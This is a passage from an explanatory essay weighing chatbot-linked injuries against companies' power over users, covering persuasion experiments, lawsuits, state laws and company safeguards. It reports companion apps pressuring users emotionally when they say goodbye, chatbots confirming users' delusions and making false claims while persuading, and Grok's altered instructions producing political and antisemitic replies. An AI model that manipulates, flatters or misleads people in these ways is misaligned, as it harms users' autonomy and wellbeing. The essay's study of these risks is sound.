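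Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits over AI, makes a similar argument about money in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He expects AI to erode democracy even if it works as intended and nobody acts in bad faith, because it will concentrate capital and leave ordinary people with less economic power, and therefore less political power.

These writers differ in how much they have to do with people who talk to chatbots.

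| Source | Main worry | Whom or what it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Whittaker, in The Next Web | Commercial power | Chatbot users and users of AI agents |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Commercial power | Users of AI agents, with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples |
| Levine, in Asia Times | Political power | People who get their information from AI |
| Lazar | Power in general | Everyone subject to automated systems, including users of ChatGPT and Claude |
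| AI Now Institute | Commercial and political power | The AI industry as a whole |
| Forethought | Seized power | Future AI more capable than top human experts |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Loss of human influence | AI in general, with short passages on AI companions |

The AI Now Institute writes that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". That describes a bank's or an employer's screening software well, but it fits chatbots less well, because people choose to use them and often find them useful. Concern about coups applies to chatbots even less. The prospect of a dictatorship makes companies' power look far more dangerous than a few dozen deaths, but a coup would depend on weapons, soldiers and advanced AI with secret loyalties, and hardly at all on whether people confide in ChatGPT. The case for ranking power over chatbot users above the injuries therefore rests mainly on companies' commercial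 and political influence, where the stakes are lower than in a coup.

### Is power wrong if nobody abuses it?

Philosophers disagree about whether a popular chatbot's users would have anything to complain about if its owner were scrupulously fair, had never steered anyone and never would.

The theory of Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University, implies that companies dominate their users. His *Domination and Subordination* (2026) starts from the Roman word *dominatio*, which described the relationship between a master and a slave. Hamilton quotes Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because his choices depend on the master staying kind. The slave will probably also adjust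 his behaviour to keep the master in a good mood.

In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gives an example from the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, an unpopular tax on its American colonies, but declared that it still had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists objected to the declaration even though the tax was gone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, private parties can dominate people as well as governments can, and traditional Roman republicanism called private domination *dominium* and domination by government *imperium*.

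A chatbot company only partly meets Pettit's conditions for domination. It can interfere in users' choices by changing what the chatbot tells them. It is less clear whether it can do so with impunity, since lawsuits, bad publicity and departing customers all hurt it. Users can also close the app, whereas a slave could not leave. Because the definition allows for degrees, it is reasonable to conclude that these companies dominate their users mildly, and that the domination will deepen if people come to depend on a single assistant for most of what they do.

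On a harm-based account, power matters only because of the harm it does or might do. Lazar cites the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer for a conception of freedom that counts the risk of interference as well as interference itself. On this view, a 5% chance that the owner will abuse the chatbot matters, but users lose nothing if there is no such chance. Pettit's critics can also object that his standard is too demanding, since nearly everyone depends on doctors, banks and employers who could harm them. Pettit answers that people can be free under someone else's power as long as they can hold the powerful to account.

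A company's long record of decent conduct is a good reason to worry less on the harm-based account, but it changes little on Pettit's, because users still need some check they can enforce. Lazar likewise argues that good ends are not enough, and that the right people must exercise power through fair procedures. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google and Apple built the Bluetooth system that contact-tracing apps needed. Their design protected privacy but made the system less useful to human contact tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

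By this reasoning, even a good safeguard is an exercise of power. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking the drinks cupboard, which limits his choices but does him no injustice. A suicidal user might later be just as grateful that a chatbot had refused to discuss methods. On Lazar's view, the company should still have to explain its rule and answer for it.

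Neither theory settles whether this power is a larger danger than the injuries. Pettit gives a reason to think unaccountable power wrongs people even when nobody uses it, but his definition provides no way to compare that wrong with a death. Someone could accept his view and still think Adam Raine's death was worse than the mild domination of every ChatGPT user. Someone who cares only about harm could consider companies' power the larger danger if they expected companies to abuse it on a large enough scale.

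### A death that has happened and an abuse that might

Both chatbot-linked deaths and companies' power over users involve uncertainty. It is usually unclear what part the chatbot played in a death. Those who put the injuries first often argue that the death itself is certain and irreversible, while the abuse of power is speculative. Hardly anyone doubts that OpenAI can change ChatGPT for all its users, but nobody knows how often a company would abuse that ability or how much damage would follow.

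The irreversibility of death is a better argument, at least against the commercial worry. OpenAI could withdraw its adverts, as it withdrew the April 2025 update, but Sophie Rottenberg's death cannot be undone. The argument is weaker against the worry about coups and against Kulveit and colleagues, who fear an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. But those dangers are also the most speculative and the least connected with today's chatbots.

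Another reply is that the two concerns are one problem, because the companies that hold the power also choose the designs that injure people. Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer advocacy group, alleges that companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have too often put short-term profits and market share before the safety of AI companion users. Tech Policy Press' *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* treats the death of Sewell Setzer and the persuasive abilities of AI models as parts of a single threat to freedom of thought. The economist Maximilian Kasy argues more generally that conflicts over AI are between groups of people, and that the real issue is who decides what AI systems optimise for.

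The GPT-4o update fits this description well, since OpenAI alone decided how to train the model and when to release it, while users bore the risk.

The two dangers only partly overlap, though. A company doesn't need great power to make a dangerous chatbot. The Belgian man who died in 2023 was using Chai, an app whose maker is not among the companies that dominate AI. A dominant company could also shift its users' political views without making any of them ill.

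Remedies for the two dangers can conflict. Levine wants more competition, so that no group of companies controls what people learn. But Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred and trusted the sycophantic chatbot, and Public Citizen blames some of the neglect of safety on competition for market share. Small companies competing for the same users might therefore flatter them more than one large company without rivals would.

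## How far can chatbot companies steer what users believe and do?

The case against companies' power over users assumes that a company could steer them. Steering means deliberately changing a chatbot in a way that moves users' beliefs or behaviour in a direction its owner chose. An owner might try to persuade people, keep them talking longer, or change the terms of a relationship they depend on. Researchers have tested persuasion in large experiments, but they know less about how companies keep people talking, and less still about what a company could gain from users' dependence.

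### Persuading people about politics

*Science* and *Nature* each published a large study of political persuasion in December 2025. The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue, and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The figures here come from the study's preprint.

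Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Giving a model information about the person added less than half a point on average. This is surprising, because many people fear that a company's main advantage would be its knowledge of its users. The models had only a few details about each person, though, and a company with years of someone's chats might do better.

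The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to explain the persuasion, since telling one model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, senior author on both studies, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A company could therefore steer people with a chatbot that makes only accurate claims, and fact-checking would not catch it.

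The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The difference probably came from the later stages of OpenAI's training, which outsiders cannot inspect. The researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by using a second program to pick its most promising replies. Large companies therefore have no monopoly on persuasive chatbots, though theirs reach far more people.

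The *Nature* study tested persuasion during real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). After about six minutes, people whose chatbot supported the other side's candidate had moved roughly 2 to 4 points towards that candidate on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports shifts of about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. The effects were weaker a month later but still present.

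The American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, but mostly made them feel warmer towards a candidate they still opposed. Rand told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts. The comparison probably favours chatbots, because participants had agreed to have a conversation, while television viewers can ignore an advert.

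Not every study has found that conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* study, which was much larger and is probably better evidence on this point, found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

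### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. In the study, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 typed conversations with an AI model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, and how much further AI moved it.

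| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by about four points.

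The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to similar limits on length and speed. Its usual replies ran to 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. This fits the earlier finding that the number of claims matters most. It also suggests that the results apply mainly to typed conversation, and canvassers who usually work face to face may be more persuasive in person.

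In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. AI can therefore change what people do with small sums as well as what they say in a survey.

### How long persuasion lasts

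Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 people after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When people had another chance to donate about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

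These results are evidence against the idea that one clever conversation could permanently change someone's politics. But a company's chatbot can talk to the same person every day, and none of these experiments measured the effect of a year of slight, consistent pressure.

Influence also depends on reach, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to get people to spend 14 minutes on a political conversation outside a paid survey. This is a serious obstacle for a political campaign, but less of one for a chatbot company, whose users already come to it with questions. The researchers also suggest that the companies that build the models could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access.

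All these experiments tested fairly open persuasion, in which a model argued for one side of an issue. In the *Nature* study, people knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A company that wanted to steer its users would probably hide the attempt. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gave Science News the example of someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and learns that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Hidden persuasion might work better because people don't resist it, or worse because it leaves less room for facts and arguments.

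A company that steered its users would have good reason to hide it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to change people's minds about economics when people perceived it as biased. But users might not notice false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had "lied or made things up".

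### Keeping people talking

Companies that run companion apps make money from subscriptions, adverts and extra features, so they have a reason to delay the end of a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six apps, after short conversations in which GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. Two of the researchers then classified the replies.

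Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some expressed hurt, some hinted at a secret, and some described physically holding the user back. The rate was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.AI, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. De Freitas has a financial stake in Flourish, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful. The audit doesn't show how often real users receive such replies, because GPT-4o played the users. The researchers also examined people's own conversations with Flourish, Cleverbot (an older chatbot) and a companion built for an earlier experiment, and only about 12% to 23% contained a farewell.

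To see whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with an ordinary farewell or with one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random.

| The chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
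| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| A complaint that the user was leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A plea not to leave it | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that manipulative replies to a user's goodbye increased engagement afterward by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because people who received an ordinary farewell sent almost nothing more. The most effective reply kept users in the conversation about 82 seconds longer. That is a large effect statistically, about one standard deviation, but far less than the hours of daily use in Adam Raine's case.

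People stayed mainly out of curiosity or to express annoyance, not because they enjoyed the conversation. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. The hint about one more thing provoked few complaints, so a company that measured only how long people stayed and how often they complained might well keep it.

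In a later review, De Freitas argues that a chatbot's displays of distress make users want to look after it, which makes leaving harder. The experiment gives this idea little support, since guilt did not explain why people stayed. But participants had only 15 minutes with the chatbot, and someone who has talked to a companion chatbot for a year may react differently.

The audit does not show that any company wrote these replies on purpose. A model trained on romantic fiction and role-play could produce them without being told to. But Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid them, so a company that knows about the pattern and leaves it in place does so by choice.

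There is less public evidence on whether companies design chatbots to bring people back. In November 2025 The New York Times reported, citing unnamed OpenAI employees, that the version of GPT-4o behind the sycophantic April update had done well in tests partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. If the report is accurate, return visits influenced which model hundreds of millions of people used, although that is different from trying to make them dependent.

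### Changing a companion that people depend on

In early 2023 the company behind Replika removed the app's erotic role-play feature, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. Users' posts became sadder and contained more language that suggested poor mental health.

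The later version also covers OpenAI's move to GPT-5. As De Freitas summarises it, both changes provoked a backlash, but Replika users showed a stronger sense of loss. In both groups, people who had described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to express poor mental health and to want the old version back.

The researchers also asked active Replika users how close they felt to various people and products. Users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology in the survey, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed than if they lost a favourite app or brand, so the reaction they anticipated seems closer to grief than to a customer's dissatisfaction.

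People who post on Reddit after an unpopular update are likely to be among the most upset, and their posts show distress but not how many people became ill. The survey asked active users to predict how they would feel. The study is still good evidence that a company can hurt some of its users just by changing its product.

A company could try to use this attachment to steer people, for example by charging for access to an old personality or having a companion recommend a product or a candidate. The Replika study shows why some users would find it hard to leave if a company did this, but it does not show that they would change their opinions or spending to keep the companion.

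Attachment can also give users some influence over the company. Replika later restored erotic role-play for existing users, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers soon after GPT-5 replaced it. In both cases, the company decided who got the old version and for how long.

Companies sometimes make these changes for users' safety. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) lists safety interventions alongside model updates and shutdowns as events that end people's relationships with chatbots. It predicts more such endings as governments require protection for vulnerable users, and finds that no platform has designed a way to handle them.

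### When Grok's instructions changed

The clearest public examples of a company altering its chatbot's political answers involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers questions on the social network X. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

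In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised stricter reviews and began publishing the instructions.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI had recently instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. The company apologised and said that a faulty update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

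xAI's explanations come from an interested party, and outsiders cannot fully check them. If they are true, the changes in February and May were deliberate acts by individuals that the company had not approved, while the July posts were an accident that followed a deliberate change. In each case, a few lines of text were enough to alter what Grok told a very large number of people. No retraining was necessary, and one person apparently had enough access to do it.

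Such changes can also be clumsy. An instruction about one political topic affected Grok's replies in unrelated conversations, and users quickly noticed, laughed at the replies, complained and took screenshots. Nobody measured whether Grok had changed anyone's beliefs, so the incidents show that a company can control a chatbot's answers, but not that it can steer users.

The public hears only about the steering attempts that someone notices, so known failures don't show that steering always fails. Even when people notice odd behavior, its cause can be hard to determine. In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and Musk blamed manipulative prompts from users. Published instructions help outsiders check such explanations, but don't help them detect a bias that a company introduces through training.

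### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives companies a more ordinary reason to influence users. When OpenAI announced its test of adverts in January 2026, it said that clearly labelled adverts would appear below ChatGPT's answers, and that ChatGPT would choose them partly based on the current conversation. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see users' conversations, and that adverts would not appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics.

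If OpenAI keeps these promises, an advert in ChatGPT is much like one beside a search result, except that people often tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. An advert would become steering if payment affected the answer itself. The donation experiment gives some idea of how well this could work, because Claude raised far more money than professional fundraisers when the researchers told it to. A chatbot that quietly promoted a sponsor's product would use the same ability. However, a donation of a few pence is a poor guide to how people buy a car or a mattress.

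Advertising can also affect a chatbot's design without changing any particular answer. An app can show more adverts the longer someone talks, so a company may want to prolong conversations even if no sponsor asks it to. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts at the time of the study of farewells. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative farewells, but Chai had the lowest of the five, so adverts alone do not explain the differences.

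### What people hand over to Claude

People may also let a chatbot shape their judgement when its owner isn't trying to influence them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers used Claude models to classify the conversations and describe groups of similar ones.

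The researchers counted conversations with "disempowerment potential", those that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace their values with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. They rated each kind of potential from none to severe. For beliefs, a case was severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. For values and actions, it was severe if the user systematically left moral judgements or decisions to Claude.

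Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* reports severe cases in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Problems were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

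A rare event can still happen often. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rate of severe distortion of beliefs as Claude, the number would be:

100,000,000 × 0.076% = 76,000 conversations a day

This is an illustration, because Sharma and colleagues expect the rate to differ between companies. The figures also count conversations, so they do not show what share of users is affected.

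The classifier is another source of uncertainty. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A conversation that a person rated moderate and the classifier rated severe would count as agreement, so the true rate of severe cases could be noticeably higher or lower.

The researchers looked for signs of actual harm as well as the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, they found signs that a user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message drafted by Claude that they then regretted. Some of these users wrote, "It wasn't me." These figures probably miss many cases, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always come back to tell it.

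Users' ratings are perhaps the most worrying result. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. The people who chose to give ratings may not be typical, but the pattern fits the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic replies. It is another reason not to train a chatbot on approval alone.

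The study is relevant to injuries because some of its severe cases closely resemble the published delusion cases. Claude confirmed users' stories of surveillance and persecution, and agreed with people who believed they were prophets or gods. The study suggests that such replies occur in ordinary use, not only among people whom researchers recruited because a chatbot had harmed them.

The study also bears on companies' power because it shows how much some people let chatbots decide for them. Users asked whether a partner was abusive, whether they were in the wrong themselves, and exactly what to write to someone they loved. They often accepted the answer without question. Anthropic stresses that these users were not "being passively manipulated", since they had asked for such answers. That fairly describes what the researchers saw, but a person who sends a chatbot's words unchanged would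 also be easy to steer if the chatbot's owner wanted to.

The study contains no evidence that Anthropic did anything of the kind, but its method could easily have missed it. The classifier judged one conversation at a time, and a slight tilt towards one political party or product, repeated across millions of conversations, might look harmless in each one.

Finding such a tilt in real use would require access to a company's data. In *Enabling independent research*, Anthropic acknowledges that outside researchers usually rely on companies' published analyses or on public collections of chats that may not be typical. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's use, and it hopes to expand the program. The institutions worked through Anthropic's analysis tool, so they still depended on the company for what they could see.

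## What has been done about these harms, and does it increase companies' power?

The main responses so far are lawsuits, a few state laws and changes companies have made to their chatbots. Some give users or outsiders a check on the companies. Others, such as scanning chats for signs of a crisis, work only if a company learns more about its users.

### What a family has to prove

Families who sue usually claim both negligence, meaning that the company was careless, and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a seller is responsible for injuries a defective product causes, even if the seller took every reasonable precaution. The rule covers products but not services. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI argues in the California cases that ChatGPT is a service, while the families say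 that choices such as putting emotional intimacy before safety are design defects. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to show what its staff should have done differently.

Companies also invoke the US Constitution's First Amendment protection of free speech. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI's developer argued that the amendment bars such a case, as it has barred similar claims over other media for decades, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE. If a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, many of the families' claims could fail whatever the chats contain.

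"Duty to warn" can refer to a warning that a company may owe users and their parents about its product, or one it may owe possible victims about a dangerous user. California's Supreme Court imposed a duty of the second kind on therapists in 1976, ruling that they must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI denies having such a duty in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned. A widow suing over the same attack alleges that ChatGPT helped plan it and argues that free speech is no defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

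Finally, a family must prove causation. In California, the company's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the death, though not necessarily the only one. Conduct generally fails this test if the person would have died anyway, so a jury has to consider what would have happened without the chatbot. The jury needs to find only that the family's account is more likely true than not.

Statistics alone might not meet even that standard. Suppose a study found that heavy chatbot use raised the risk of suicide by 50%. Where 100 heavy users would have died without the chatbot, 150 now die, and the share of deaths due to the chatbot is:

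50 / 150 ≈ 33%

Any one of these deaths would probably have happened anyway. A family would need evidence about the particular person, such as a transcript, to show that their relative's death was one of the 50.

### The Garcia ruling and the settlement

The best-known ruling on these questions came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit that Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, brought in federal court in Florida. The defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. A judge considering such a request assumes that the allegations are true, so she decided only which claims could go forward and did not decide whether they were correct.

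Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, including its failure to confirm users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the chats. She found that the company owed a duty of care because, by releasing the app, it had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. The claim about missing warnings survived because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. Conway also let claims proceed against Google, which had allegedly supplied the technology behind the chatbot.

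On free speech, Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive information. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. The defendants had compared the output to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view they had not explained why a language model's words express anything.

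In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that words strung together are speech by definition, and that a court could reasonably ask only whose speech they are. He also thinks the line between an app's design and its content is illusory, because discussing a defect requires discussing what the app does. This objection is strong against the claim about human mannerisms, which a chatbot displays through its words, but weaker against the claim about age checks, which do not depend on what the chatbot writes. Goldman argued that the First Amendment prohibits the government from requiring such checks, but a month later the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites. Whether a state can require them for chatbots is a separate question.

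The case ended before a higher court could consider any of this. FIRE notes that a defendant cannot automatically appeal such a ruling right away. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle with several families, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. ABC17 News reported that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The settlements compensate families without the risk of a trial, but they do not establish whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

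### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California has grouped many of the lawsuits against OpenAI under one judge because they raise the same questions. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers Zane Shamblin's family and several other early plaintiffs. According to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, the group had about two dozen cases in July, when plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that it could reach 50 or more. The San Francisco Focal put the number of cases at 33 on 1 December. That figure comes from a single local outlet, but it fits the July count.

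OpenAI has not managed to move every lawsuit into this group. Daily Journal reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to wait for the state courts in a federal case over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death. He reasoned that a claim about missing warnings depends on which risks a company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about the risks of self-harm and of harm to others. A victory for the Raines would therefore not automatically decide a case about a killing.

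State governments have also sued. Kentucky brought the first such case in January 2026, accusing Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that these complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones.

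The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Their examples include chats that encouraged suicide, violence or delusions. They also claim that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make people dependent. In November, California's attorney general brought a further lawsuit over allegedly deceptive safety claims, calling OpenAI a "public nuisance" (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

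A state suing for deception has to show that the company misled consumers, but unlike a plaintiff claiming wrongful death, it usually doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular person to die. The states could therefore win without resolving the hardest scientific question, which is whether chatbots cause such deaths, and a win would be little evidence either way.

As of early December 2026, no court had decided after a trial that a chatbot caused a suicide, psychosis or a killing. Higher courts also had not settled whether a chatbot is a product, whether its output is protected speech, or when a company must warn someone about a dangerous user.

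### What the laws require

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. It defines them by their capabilities, such as sustaining a relationship over many conversations, and exempts programs used only for purposes like customer service. The law may therefore cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, even though their makers don't market them as companions.

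The law prohibits a company from offering a companion chatbot unless it has a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The company must publish this procedure, which has to include referring suicidal users to a crisis service. If people could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must tell them that it is AI. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or urging them towards sexual conduct. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without including personal information. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

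New York has a similar law, in force since November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal ideation and to regularly remind users of all ages that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general, not injured users, enforces the law.

These are fairly low standards. ChatGPT had already given Adam Raine crisis referrals many times, so requiring them would not by itself have prevented the replies his parents complain about. A reminder that the chatbot is AI would probably do as little for someone in Jonathan Gavalas's position. The right to sue may matter more, because it gives companies a reason to do more than the minimum.

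More laws are likely. In February 2026, politicians of both parties were considering stricter rules on children's safety and privacy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* notes that technology companies would prefer federal rules to rules that vary by state.

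### What the companies changed

Crisis messages are the oldest and simplest safeguard. OpenAI also offers parental controls, which let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. If the system detects signs that the teenager may be in acute danger, people review the case and can alert the parent. This partly addresses the problem in Sophie Rottenberg's case, where the chatbot could only write another message, but it doesn't cover adults like her, and it requires the teenager to agree to link accounts.

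In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get stricter settings. Character.AI went further in 2025 and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company called this step more conservative than those of many competitors.

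The measured effects are changes in what chatbots write. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a new version of GPT-5 replied as desired in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company designed and scored that test itself. In the independent DelusionEval results, GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm far more often than GPT-4o. Researchers have yet to show that any of these safeguards, or either state's law, has reduced injuries. The yearly reports under SB 243 will not show whether they have, because a rise in referrals could mean better detection, more users or more distress.

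### Detecting a crisis means reading private chats

Most of the stronger safeguards that families want require a company to monitor what users write. The Raines say in their complaint that OpenAI could have flagged their son's messages for human review, and that it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Other lawsuits ask OpenAI to alert an emergency contact as soon as a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ConsumerAffairs reports. To do this, the company would have to analyse everyone's conversations, keep a record of whom to call, and decide when to tell someone else what a user has said in private.

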